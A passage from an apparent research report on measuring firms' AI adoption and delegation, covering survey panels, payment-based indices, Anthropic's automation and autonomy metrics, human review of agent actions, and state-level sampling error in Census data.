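If a share p of firms use AI, the variance across firms is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at an adoption rate of 10%, 0.16 at 20%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.16 again at 80%. It rises until half of firms use AI and then falls, regardless of how quickly they recover from disturbances. The adoption rate also determines the skewness, (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), which is 1.5 at 20% and zero at 50%. Neither statistic therefore adds any information beyond the adoption rate itself.

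The variance between states or sectors can still change. Suppose the national rate is 20% and all states have the same number of firms. If every state is at 20%, the variance between states is zero. If half the states are at 10% and half at 30%, the variance between states is 0.01, and the average variance within states falls from 0.16 to 0.15. The total variance across all firms is 0.16 in both cases.

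### Starts, stops and returns

Two populations of firms can have the same adoption rate but very different turnover among the firms that use AI. In this example, each population has 1,000 firms, and 200 of them use AI in any given quarter.

| Each quarter | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Users that stop | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Non-users that start | 10 of 800 (1.25%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
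| Adoption rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of a disturbance left after a quarter | 94% | 50% |

The last row, 1 minus the starting rate minus the stopping rate, is the coefficient a from the equation for critical slowing down. If a security scare cut AI use to 10% in both populations, a year later the rate would be back to 19.4% in Population B but only 12.3% in Population A. Before the scare, a repeated cross-section would have shown 20% for both, but two waves of a panel would have revealed the difference.

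This calculation leaves out imitation. If each extra percentage point of adoption in Population B raised a non-user's chance of starting by half a point, the coefficient would rise by 0.5 × 0.8, from 0.5 to 0.9, because 80% of firms are non-users. Individual firms would start and stop using AI as often as before, but the adoption rate would recover more slowly. Such feedback could produce a tipping point, so a researcher would also have to test whether firms start more often where more of their competitors use AI.

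Wrong answers make firms appear to start or stop using AI when they have not. Suppose 200 firms use AI and 800 do not, none of them changes, and 5% answer wrongly in each wave, independently of their earlier answer. The survey would find about 230 users each time, and about 21% of them would seem to have stopped by the next wave. Such mistakes are easy to make when a different employee fills in the form. A third wave helps to expose them, and at least three waves are needed to see a firm stop using AI and then return to it.

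Published adoption rates sometimes fall. *Census Bureau Says Corporate AI Adoption is Slowing* (Holmes, 2025) reported a drop among American firms with at least 250 employees from a June peak of roughly 15%. In Japan, the share of firms with at least 100 employees using AI or connected devices fell from 14% to 12% between 2019 and 2020, according to the OECD's *An overview of prior research on the diffusion of artificial intelligence*. If the Japanese fall was real, it is impossible to tell from the rates alone whether, for example, 2% of firms stopped and none started, or 8% stopped and 6% started.

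### Linked waves of national surveys

Researchers can build a panel from a repeated survey by linking the records of firms that answered more than once. Lo Turco and Sterlacchini (2024), in *Factors Enhancing AI Adoption by Firms. Evidence from France*, did this with the 2019 and 2021 waves of France's survey of business technology, which cover AI use in 2018 and 2020. They separated firms that kept using AI from firms that started using it. Data security systems, technology training and recruitment, and the collection of customer information online made both starting and continuing more likely. The version they published in 2026 covers only first-time adoption.

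Fontanelli (2025) linked one wave to payroll and company accounts, which gave a sample of about 9,000 French firms for 2018. A panel restricted to firms in both waves would be smaller.

About 15,000 firms answer each wave of Canada's Survey of Digital Technology and Internet Use, which is required by law. In *Waiting for Takeoff*, Vu, Li and colleagues (2024) found just over 2,000 firms that had answered in both 2019 and 2021, or about one in seven. Because the survey is compulsory, most of the others were probably left out of one year's sample rather than refusing to answer. The person in charge of technology at each firm chooses from a list that includes machine learning, virtual agents, speech recognition and software that automates workflows or assists decisions. Researchers can use the records through a network of secure data centres.

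To test whether AI raises productivity, Vu and colleagues compared firms that started using it with firms that never did. They dropped every firm that already used AI in 2019, which removed all the firms that could have stopped using it. There would have been few of these anyway. At the national adoption rate of 3.7% in 2021, 2,000 firms would include about 74 users, and an estimate that 20% of them stopped would have a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. The true number of users was probably somewhat higher, because large firms use AI more and are more likely to appear in several samples.

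The two-year gap also hides short episodes of AI use. A firm that bought a chatbot in 2020 and cancelled it before the 2021 survey would count as a non-user throughout. In Population B, only 0.4% of a disturbance would remain after two years.

Li and Liu (2025), in *AI Adoption and Its Impact on Business Performance*, added the 2023 wave and looked separately at firms that used AI in at least two of the three waves. That group mixes continuous users with firms that stopped and restarted, although the underlying records could separate them. They used the panel without survey weights, so any turnover measured from it would describe the linked firms, not Canadian businesses as a whole.

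Firms in the Canadian data also differ in lasting ways, which can make recovery look slow. Statistics Canada's *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms* (2026) reports that labour productivity is 16.8% higher among AI users than among similar non-users. The difference falls to 10.2% after controlling for productivity before adoption. It falls to 5.1%, which is not statistically significant, after also controlling for cloud computing, data analytics and other capabilities.

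### Panels of executives and managers

Central banks survey the same executives every month or quarter, and some have added questions about AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. Survey staff recruit the American and British executives by telephone, check their identities and do not pay them. This guards against impostors, who can be as many as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys aimed at narrow groups.

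The CFO Survey, which the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta run with Duke University, is a separate quarterly panel of finance chiefs. The Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026) reports 603 responses from panel members, plus others from a professional association. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) analyses nearly 750 responses, so roughly a fifth came from outside the panel. More than half of the firms had already invested in AI, but a record of past investment can't show whether a firm later stopped using it.

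In Germany, the economic research institute ZEW has run a quarterly survey in its current form since 2011. *Will AI Replace Juniors* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) uses the mid-2026 wave, which covered 1,435 firms with at least five employees in manufacturing and the information economy. The one-page questionnaire goes by post to chief executives. It asked which of six kinds of AI application the firm used, and firms used 2.2 on average. Managers also said whether they would use AI instead of hiring a junior employee, and how much human oversight the work would need.

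| Panel | Responses | How often each firm is surveyed | Recent AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, US | About 1,000 | Monthly | November 2025 |
| CFO Survey, US | 603 from the panel | Quarterly | November to December 2025 |
| Decision Maker Panel, UK | About 2,500 | Monthly | February to April 2025; November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Bundesbank Online Panel, Germany | 8,000 to 9,000 a quarter, about 2,500 on AI | Quarterly | January 2026 |
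| Business Outlook Scenarios Survey, Australia | Over 500, with 602 on AI | Monthly | December 2025 |
| ZEW survey, Germany | 1,000 to 1,500, with 1,435 on AI | Quarterly | June to August 2026 |

The panels are surveyed often, but not every survey includes AI questions. The Atlanta Fed had asked them only once by April 2026, as Allen notes, and ZEW changes its special topic from wave to wave. The British panel is the most promising for measuring turnover in AI use because, according to Davis, the Bank of England asked its AI questions in two rounds about nine months apart. If 1,500 firms answered in both rounds and 1,000 of them used AI in the first, a stopping rate of 10% would have a standard error of just under 1 percentage point, far smaller than Canada's linked waves could provide.

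Attrition, the loss of firms between waves, could still bias the result. Suppose 100 of those 1,000 users stop using AI, and 90% of continuing users answer the next wave but only 60% of those that stopped do. The measured stopping rate would be 60/870, or 6.9%, instead of 10%. Firms would seem more likely to keep using AI than they are, and recovery would look slower. Frequent panels also have gaps because firms sometimes skip a wave. If each firm has a 70% chance of answering in any wave, only 24% will answer four times in a row.

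Outside researchers can download the tables behind the four-country study. Yotzov and colleagues refer readers to a 2024 overview by Bunn and others that explains how to obtain the British panel's data. Following firms over time requires each firm's individual answers, because a table of adoption rates doesn't show which firms started or stopped using AI.

### Scores from company filings

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses company filings instead of questionnaires. Large listed American companies must describe their business each year in a filing called a 10-K, and the law forbids materially false statements in it. Yu and colleagues extracted the paragraphs that mention AI and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each company from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means no evidence of current use, 3 means AI is part of particular products or processes, and 5 means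 it is central to strategy and financial performance.

The panel has 510 firms and 4,561 yearly observations from 2016 to 2025, about 89% of a complete panel. The share of firms scoring 4 or 5 rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025. The paper lists every firm's yearly scores, so anyone can count how many scores rose or fell without applying for access.

A five-point score avoids the p(1 − p) problem because its average doesn't determine its variance. The average is 3 both when every firm scores 3 and when half score 1 and half score 5, but the variance is zero in the first case and 4 in the second. Calculating the variance this way treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which is doubtful. The scores also reflect how a company writes about AI. Companies often reuse passages from the previous year's filing, so a firm could keep its score after abandoning a project. A high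 score may also mean that a firm sells AI. Two thirds of the firms that scored 4 or 5 in 2025 were in the technology sector.

The sample may leave out many firms that shrank or collapsed. The index replaces some members every year, so a full record of a decade's membership should contain well over 510 companies. Yu and colleagues most likely started from recent members and followed them back in time.

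Even ten yearly scores are few for estimating slow recovery. The usual way to remove lasting differences between firms is to measure each firm against its own average. In a short panel, this lowers the estimated coefficient linking one year's score to the next, an error known as Nickell bias. With ten waves, a true coefficient of 0.5 would come out at about 0.32 and one of 0.9 at about 0.63. With three waves, as in Canada, the same coefficients would come out at −0.25 and −0.05. A statistician can correct for this, but the correction assumes that firms behaved the same way throughout, which is hard to believe given the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022.

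### The Ramp AI Index and the official rate

Payment records could track firms at much shorter intervals. Ramp sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, and its research also advertises its data. According to Yu and colleagues, the Ramp AI Index uses card and invoice transactions from more than 50,000 American clients. It counts a business as an adopter if it made any payment for an AI product in the period, so a single employee's chatbot subscription is enough.

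In January 2026 Ramp put adoption at 46.6% for the previous month, while the Census Bureau's figure was about 18%. In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, argues that the undercount arose because the Bureau's earlier question asked about AI in "producing goods or services", a phrase that confused software companies and missed AI in finance, sales and customer service.

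The Census Bureau had reached much the same view from its own interviews. Kharazian quotes the Bureau as reporting that some respondents thought the question did not apply to them because they did not see themselves as producers. Others first answered no, then turned out to be using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. These answers were among the Bureau's reasons for changing the wording in November 2025. Kharazian spoke to a Census economist who had opposed the change because it broke the series.

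The Census figure rose from about 10% to 17.3% when the question's wording changed, which closed only about a fifth of the gap with Ramp's 46.6%. Much of the remaining gap probably exists because Ramp's data cover only firms that chose a young financial technology company, and such firms are likely to buy other new software too. Allen considers the Census survey the best source for the share of American businesses that use AI.

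Another set of payment records supports this explanation. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* finds that 6.5% of small firms that started in 2025 paid for an AI tool in their first month, up from 4.1% of those that started in 2024. New firms may take longer than a month to subscribe, so the figure isn't directly comparable to Ramp's. But it shows that measuring adoption by payments does not by itself produce a rate near 50%.

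Ramp's index understates adoption when firms use free tools. Ramp found that only 4.3% of businesses paid Google for AI, but Kharazian says this probably misses many that use Gemini at no extra charge through their Google office software. The index overstates adoption when firms pay for subscriptions that nobody uses. Ramp's ranking of industries is more dependable than its estimates of overall adoption. Across sectors, its 2025 rates had a correlation of 0.87 with the S&P 500 scores.

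Free tools and billing habits affect measured turnover (firms starting and stopping AI use) more than the measured level of adoption. A firm would appear to have stopped using AI if it cancelled ChatGPT and switched to the Gemini already included in its office software, or if it moved its subscription to another bank's card. A firm that pays for a year in advance would appear to stop and restart every year unless Ramp spread the payment over the twelve months.

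Panels based on surveys miss a different kind of change, which occurs when a firm switches from one AI application to another. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, points out that one firm may run many AI applications at once, each for a different purpose, and proposes recording applications instead of firms. A retailer that drops a writing assistant and starts using AI to reorder stock would answer yes in both waves, so even a perfect panel of yes-or-no answers would record no change.

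## Do any of these sources measure delegation?

An accountant who asks a chatbot to explain a tax rule and one who lets software prepare and file the return count the same in an adoption rate, although only the second has delegated the work. A few newer survey questions and some usage records are meant to distinguish the two.

### The Census Bureau's question about tasks

The largest survey on this point is the AI supplement to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), which ran in the winter of 2025–26. It asked firms that used AI whether, in the previous six months, AI had come to "perform a task previously done by an employee", "supplement or enhance" an employee's task, or introduce a task no employee had done before. Firms could choose more than one answer. Those that chose the first then had to say whether AI had taken over a small, moderate or large number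 of tasks.

Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of firms using AI used it only to assist with tasks, and that 91% used it at least partly that way. Among firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. So at most 34% of firms using AI had replaced any tasks, and at most 10% had replaced a moderate or large number. Since 18% of all firms used AI, less than 2% of all firms had replaced that many.

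Firms could be delegating a good deal to AI despite these low figures. The question counts tasks without regard to their size, so an insurer that lets AI settle every routine claim has replaced one task and could truthfully answer "a small number". A firm that has used AI for its bookkeeping since it opened has replaced nothing, because no employee ever kept the books. If AI drafts a whole report that an employee skims and signs, the firm may well describe this as assistance.

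The supplement did not ask whether anyone checks the AI's work or can undo it, or whether firms use AI agents, meaning systems that take actions such as running code or sending messages. It also provides no time series because, according to the Census Bureau's *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025), the Bureau planned it for a single cycle and changed the question about tasks used in its earlier supplement.

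The employment results offer indirect evidence about delegation. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their workforce, but Bonney and colleagues found that these reductions were more common among firms that used AI in more business functions and had invested more in it. After they accounted for those two factors, wider use by individual workers had no significant link to job cuts. AI built into a firm's operations is therefore probably closer to delegation than a chatbot that an employee uses, but both count equally toward the adoption rate.

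### What workers report

Workers know better than head-office managers which parts of their jobs they have handed to AI. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), from the AI research group Epoch AI, reports the group's July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults. The questions covered ten common tasks, such as analysing data and maintaining records. One in five workers said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor.

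This question measures delegation directly, but it leaves out workers who hand over part of their own job, which is the more common case in the models of skill loss. A separate question about how much of each task AI performs covers these workers. AI did most or all of the work for 10% of people who design computer systems or software, and for less than 7% of people doing any other task.

Epoch AI also asked what workers did with the output. They used 66% of it unchanged or with minor edits, including 6% with no changes. However, editing is a poor measure of review, because the data doesn't distinguish a paragraph that someone read closely and found correct from one that nobody read.

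Time savings are an even weaker substitute for a measure of delegation. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of American workers had used AI for at least one of 11 work tasks, and that 31% of those who had used it in the last week saved one to two hours. In Epoch AI's survey, workers saved time on 53% of the tasks where AI did most or all of the work, but also on 37% of those where it only helped, so workers in a place could save many hours with AI while delegating very little to it.

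European data show that adoption can be a poor proxy for delegation. Generative AI use is correlated with workers' reports of technology taking over their tasks, but *From Exposure to Adoption* finds that the correlation disappears after controlling for differences between occupations. The original correlation may have arisen because workers whose jobs were already changing took up AI sooner.

Epoch AI's sample would give about 22 people per US state, too few to compare states. There is also no time series yet. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) is the first wave of a monthly survey that began in October 2026 with 2,015 adults, and several of its questions differ from those asked in March and July.

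### Anthropic's five types of interaction

Usage records avoid the problem of what people remember or choose to admit. Anthropic has a Claude model read a sample of conversations and assign each to one of five types, which Appel and colleagues define as follows:

- Directive: the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth.
- Feedback loop: the user hands over a task and reports back on the result as needed.
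- Task iteration: the user and Claude work on the task together over several rounds.
- Learning: the user asks for information or an explanation.
- Validation: the user asks for comments on their own work.

Directive and feedback loop use make up the automation share, and the other three categories count as augmentation. "Translate this document" is directive. A request to edit an email, followed by a request to make it more casual, is a feedback loop. Directive use fits the definition of delegation best, since a feedback loop can involve a lot of human input.

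The table shows the results for Claude.ai. The figures for feedback loops are the automation share minus the directive share. Claude could not classify the remaining 3 to 4% of conversations.

| Conversations collected | Directive | Feedback loop | Automation share | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 27% | 14% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 10% | 49% | 47% |
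| November 2025 | 32% | 13% | 45% | 52% |

In September 2025, Appel and colleagues wrote that directive use was accelerating. In the next three months of data, it fell back by more than half of the rise. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as memory between conversations, had encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively, but still thought the underlying trend was towards automation. In February 2026, augmentation rose slightly again.

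In November 2025, 64% of API records from businesses using Claude were directive, compared with 32% of conversations on Claude.ai. Part of this gap may come from the method, because Anthropic sees each API record as a single request and response, with no link to what came before. A person who revises a contract through ten rounds in a legal app could therefore appear as ten separate instructions.

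The automation share also has the wrong denominator for a warning, because it measures delegation as a share of conversations with Claude rather than of all the work people do. Suppose an office has 100 tasks a week and uses Claude for 10 of them, handing over 4 completely. A year later it uses Claude for 50 and hands over 20 completely. The automation share is 40% in both years, but the office has gone from delegating 4% of its work to 20%.

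Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with low Claude use per person were more likely to hand over complete tasks, even after controlling for the mix of tasks, while people in high-use countries worked with Claude more collaboratively. Ranking countries by Claude use per person would therefore tend to produce the opposite order from ranking them by automation share.

### The autonomy score

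In January 2026 Anthropic introduced a separate score for how much decision-making users leave to Claude, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Anthropic gives the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is highly automated because the user gives one instruction and takes the result, but leaves Claude little autonomy because the original text determines most of the answer. Conversely, a shop owner might spend an hour discussing a business plan with Claude and adopt nearly all of Claude's choices, which would count as augmentation with high autonomy.

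The two measures even rank Anthropic's products in opposite orders on delegation. API use is more automated than Claude.ai use, but Claude.ai users give Claude more autonomy on average.

Autonomy is probably the more relevant measure for the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since a million delegated translations transfer few decisions. But its scale is hard to interpret, because nobody knows whether a move from 2 to 3 transfers as much authority as a move from 3 to 4, and a country average weights the two equally.

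The score provides the best evidence so far that people can delegate more or less of the same work. In June 2026 Anthropic compared Claude Code, its programming tool, with ordinary chats and sessions in Cowork, its product for long tasks. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more on the same kinds of task, and the rest because they used Claude Code for different kinds of output.

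Blog posts illustrate the larger part. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the median session in Claude Code had one human prompt. More capable models do not fully explain this, because Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among sessions that used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's model lines. A company that moved its staff from chat or Cowork to Claude Code could therefore increase delegation considerably while its adoption rate stayed at 100%.

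### Changes of classifier and product

Both measures depend on the model that does the labelling. The older classifier put the August 2025 automation share at 45% instead of 49%, so the rise since January would have been 4 points instead of 8. Appel and colleagues still found a significant increase in directive use across many kinds of occupation, so some of the rise was very likely real.

Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 for the November data. The automation share fell by 4 points between August and November, the same size as the gap that the previous switch produced on identical conversations. Anthropic describes such effects as modest, which is fair for judging whether most use is automated, but a warning statistic depends on much smaller changes.

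An error of 4 points in every state would leave the differences between states unchanged. But if the classifier's errors vary with language or the kind of work, a new version would change the scores of some places more than others. Anthropic's checks don't rule this out. The company compared the newer scores, including autonomy, with a human researcher's judgement on a small set of conversations and aimed only for "directional accuracy". That would show that one kind of task involves more autonomy than another, but not that scores are comparable between Brazil and Japan.

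Programmers moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code cause a more systematic bias, because the people who delegate most tend to disappear from the records that include location. Suppose a state has 100 conversations on Claude.ai, 45 of them automated, and 20 of the automated ones move to Claude Code. The state's automation share on Claude.ai falls from 45% to 31% (25 of 80), even though delegation has stayed the same or risen.

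The API data also do not simply pick up the usage that the website loses. Anthropic reports that automation fell sharply in its API data between November 2025 and February 2026, as Claude Code grew to a large share of the sample. Claude Code splits a programming job into many small requests, which the classifier labels as distinct tasks. This may have contributed to the fall, because a fragment of a long job may not look like a complete task that someone has delegated.

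### Review, reversal and remaining skill

How long a person works alongside the AI matters less if someone checks the result carefully and can change it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to measuring whether this happens. Anthropic had Claude assess the circumstances of 998,481 tool calls from the API, each a single action by an agent. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

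The first figure has errors in both directions. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The figure also misses any review of an agent's work that a customer's staff do later, in systems Anthropic can't observe.

The two figures also don't measure how often irreversible actions are taken without a human involved. If irreversible actions were as likely as any others to involve a person, about 0.2% of calls would be both irreversible and without a human, but the true share could be anything from zero to 0.8%. An action that is reversible in principle may also never be reversed in practice. For example, a bank can withdraw a mistaken loan refusal only if somebody with the authority to do so finds out about it.

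Even in Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, users' oversight appears to weaken with experience if measured by approvals but to strengthen if measured by interruptions. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in.

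Human attention limits either method. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic is an extreme case, but at any firm, a manager who says that people review the AI's work may mean that they read all of it or a twentieth of it.

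The hardest thing to observe is whether people could still do the work themselves. Researchers would need to measure this as well as delegation, because the tipping point in Huang and Vishnoi's model depends on both skill and delegation. Anthropic has Claude judge whether each user could have completed the task alone. In November 2025, Claude judged that users could have done so for 96% of requests about managing personal life and 82% of those about software development. By February 2026, it judged users slightly less likely to be able to do their tasks without AI. Their skills may have been fading, or they may have been attempting harder tasks.

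Finding out whether AI use erodes skills requires a test, because users may not notice the loss until they have to work without AI. In Anthropic's spring 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most said so about as often as the rest. Anthropic acknowledges that skills can erode even while people report learning more.

### Official questions on agents and human review

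Statistical offices have so far mostly counted technologies and uses. Eurostat's survey comes nearest to measuring delegation, but its item on workflows and decisions does not separate unattended automation from advice to managers. Spain's national statistics institute, INE, reports that 39% of AI-using firms selected this item, rising to 55% of those with at least 250 employees. ITU's list of the survey's other AI topics includes the purpose of use, the processing of personal data and measures against bias, but not human review.

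The UK's Office for National Statistics reports an adoption rate, the share of businesses with at least ten employees that use at least one AI technology, which rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) finds that 28.2% of AI-using firms used "virtual agents or chat bots", up from 24.8% a year earlier. This category does not separate simple customer chatbots from software that can issue a refund itself.

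More surveys are also asking individuals about AI. In September 2026, Statistics Canada added questions on generative AI to a supplement of its Labour Force Survey, beginning with whether people are aware of such tools (*Labour Market Indicators*, 2026). In the United States, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* proposes an annual federal supplement in which workers would report tasks that AI has taken over. This would be a better measure of delegation than hours saved, but it would still not show whether anyone checks the results.

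Two surveys discussed earlier come closer to measuring delegated decisions, but both have limits. Eurobarometer's 2% figure covers only the extreme case of full automation, and the ZEW question about human oversight concerns a hypothetical choice.

### Usage measures as partial proxies

There is still a reasonable case for using the automation share and the autonomy score. They record what people do, in far greater numbers than any survey of workers, and they can change from month to month. A warning statistic depends only on relative changes, so a measure that is too high by the same amount everywhere would still work. The comparison of blog posts suggests that the autonomy score responds to real differences in how people work. The automation share is also consistent with users' own reports, since people with more automated sessions said in Anthropic's survey that AI could do more of their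 job.

These arguments support the measures as descriptions of how people use one company's products, but they give weaker support for using them to describe places. The errors vary because product changes affect programmers first, and programmers are concentrated in a few states and countries. The bias also grows as delegation increases, because heavy delegation moves into business software that has no published location. A falling automation share on Claude.ai is therefore not evidence that a region is delegating less. A rise within the same tasks, in the same product and under the same classifier, would be better evidence of increasing delegation, but only among Claude users.

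A proper measure would start from work instead of from AI use:

delegated share = hours of work handed to AI with little human input / hours of all work

Hours here are the time a person would need to do the work, so a task counts the same however quickly AI completes it. The denominator includes work done without AI. If an office's weekly work would take people 1,000 hours and AI does 50 hours' worth of it largely alone, the delegated share is 5%, regardless of the number of conversations involved.

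Four further facts would have to accompany this share:

- whether the AI only proposes an action, or also carries it out
- what fraction of its output a person examines before it takes effect, and how often that person changes or rejects it
- who can reverse the result, and how quickly
- how well the people responsible perform the same task without AI, as measured by a test.

Most of these questions have no single answer for a firm. A hospital might review every AI-written diagnosis and none of its AI-written appointment letters. This strengthens Castellacci's argument for recording individual applications instead of firms. The US federal inventory that he analyses already lists 3,611 AI applications, and the UK has a public register of algorithmic tools in government. No comparable register covers private firms, where most of the delegation that matters for a warning would take place.

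## How large must differences between places be to exceed sampling error?

Published adoption rates differ more between places than true adoption rates do, because sampling error raises some and lowers others. In a single two-week wave of the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), sampling error probably accounts for roughly two thirds of the variance between states.

### Splitting the observed variance

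Suppose place i has a true rate θᵢ and the survey gives xᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the sampling error. The variance of a sum is the sum of the two variances plus twice their covariance. If the errors have nothing to do with the true rates or with one another, the covariance is zero, which leaves:

observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

The sampling variance of a single rate is the square of its standard error. For a rate p based on n responses:

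sampling variance = D · p(1 − p) / n

D is the design effect, the factor by which weighting and clustering raise the variance above that of a simple random sample. Bonney and colleagues counted about 117,000 responses over six waves, or 19,500 per wave. That is an average of 375 for each of the 52 state-level units. At an adoption rate of 18%, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Share of all responses | Responses per wave | One wave, D = 1 | One wave, D = 2 | Six waves, D = 1 | Six waves, D = 2 |
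|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,950 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average state | 375 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.3% | about 60 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The true design effect, D, is probably closer to 1 than to 2. Unequal weights are the main factor that would raise it, but weights vary little in BTOS because the Census Bureau does not give large firms a higher chance of selection (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024, *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*). Even if half the respondents had twice the weight of the other half, D would be only 1.11.

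National figures from the Bureau's first AI supplement, in the winter of 2023–24, provide a check. The estimated adoption rate was 5.0%, with a published standard error of 0.05 points. A simple random sample of the same size, about 164,500 responses, would have had a standard error of 0.054 points, so D was about 1. The same comparison gives a D of about 2 for the share of firms that did not expect to use AI within six months, which was 70.6%. Since the Bureau's standard errors are uncertain by roughly a quarter, these values of D are uncertain by about half.

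Standard errors for sectors are similar in size. In the pooled data from 2023–24, they were at most 1 point in every sector except management, where they were 2.4 to 2.7 points. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, puts them at about 1 to 3 points for single waves in late 2025.

### The states in April 2026

SmartAsset's *AI Attitudes, Adoption, and Benefits by State* (2026) lists BTOS rates for 48 states as of 5 April. SmartAsset, a personal finance site, describes them as shares of workers, but BTOS counts businesses. The rates range from 8.4% in Hawaii to 27.4% in Wyoming, with a standard deviation of 4.0 percentage points (a variance of 15.9 squared points).

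The amount to subtract is the average of the states' sampling variances, which is much larger than the sampling variance of a state of average size because small states have such large ones. In the table, a state with 60 responses has a sampling variance of 25 squared points, while one with 1,950 has less than 1. If 19,500 responses are divided among the 48 states in proportion to population, the average is about 9 squared points when D is 1. Small states tend to have more businesses per resident, so 8 is probably closer. The true variance would then be about 8, or a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If D were 2, the sampling variance would be about 16, and sampling error alone could account for all the differences between states.

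Figures covering a longer period help to choose between these possibilities. In Mental Floss' *Map Shows the U.S. States Where AI Use Is Surging*, state rates from surveys between January and March 2026 range only from 10.8% in West Virginia to 23.2% in Colorado. The highest and lowest of about 50 values in a normal distribution are typically 4.5 standard deviations apart, so the variance was about 7.6 squared points. If these figures combine six waves, sampling error accounts for 1.3 to 2.7 of that, leaving a true variance of 5 to 6. If so, sampling error accounted for about 10 of the 15.9 squared points of variance in April, and D was about 1.25.

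Iowa was among the five lowest states in the January-to-March figures, but in the April wave its rate was 18.2%, just above the average of the 48 states. Hawaii and Wyoming, both with few respondents, had the most extreme rates in April. Without them, the variance would have been 12.6 instead of 15.9.

Subtracting the sampling variance removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. A variance computed from 48 states has a relative standard error of about 20%, which here is 3.2 squared points. If the true variance is 6, that standard error is more than half of it.

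The sampling variance also changes over time, so researchers have to recalculate it for every wave. The response rate averaged 16% in the 2023–24 supplement and around 10% two years later. Fewer responses raised the sampling variance by 41% at any given adoption rate. If the true variance had stayed at 6 while the sampling variance rose from 7.1 to 10, the observed variance would have risen by 22% without any change in businesses' behavior. Growth in adoption also raises the sampling variance, because p(1 − p) rises by 27% when the adoption rate goes from 18% to 25%.

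### Pooling waves

Combining six waves divides the sampling variance by six and evens out the differences between the survey's six rotation groups. Even then, many differences between states remain uncertain. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* compares the state's adoption rate of 18.9% in the latest supplement with 17.9% nationally and concludes that the 1-point gap is within the margin of error. North Carolina has about 3% of US businesses, so it would have had roughly 3,500 responses and a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 points.

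Pooling also smooths out some of the fluctuations that a warning depends on. If half of a state's deviation from its normal level remains from one two-week wave to the next, averaging six waves reduces the variance of these fluctuations to 39% of its original value and the sampling variance to 17%. If 90% of the deviation remains, the average retains 82% of the fluctuations' variance. Pooling therefore improves the signal-to-noise ratio in both cases, especially when recovery is slow.

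Pooling the data into separate 12-week periods gives about four figures a year instead of 26, so a warning that developed within a few months could arrive too late. A rolling 12-week average would still give a figure every two weeks, but successive averages would share five of their six waves. Sampling error alone would therefore produce a correlation of 5/6, or 0.83, between one figure and the next, which could easily be mistaken for slow recovery.

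Researchers who study growth or lasting differences can do without this detail. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues fitted a straight line through 12 waves to set aside sampling error. This works for estimating the growth rate, but it treats every departure from the line as noise. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance* pools observations from the second quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026 to study industries within states. For BTOS, pooling over that period also combines answers from before and after the November 2025 wording change.

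### Fewer respondents for questions about delegation

Only firms that use AI can say whether it has replaced tasks, so the sample for this question is much smaller. The NC Department of Commerce reports that 10.1% of AI-using businesses nationally and 10.0% in North Carolina said AI had replaced an employee's task.

In an average state, about 405 of the 2,250 respondents to the whole supplement would use AI, and the share of these users that had replaced a task would have a standard error of 1.5 points. A state with 0.3% of responses would have about 63 AI users, and the standard error would be 3.8 points. A design effect of 2 would raise that error to more than half of the estimate, and the Bureau would withhold the figure under its rule.

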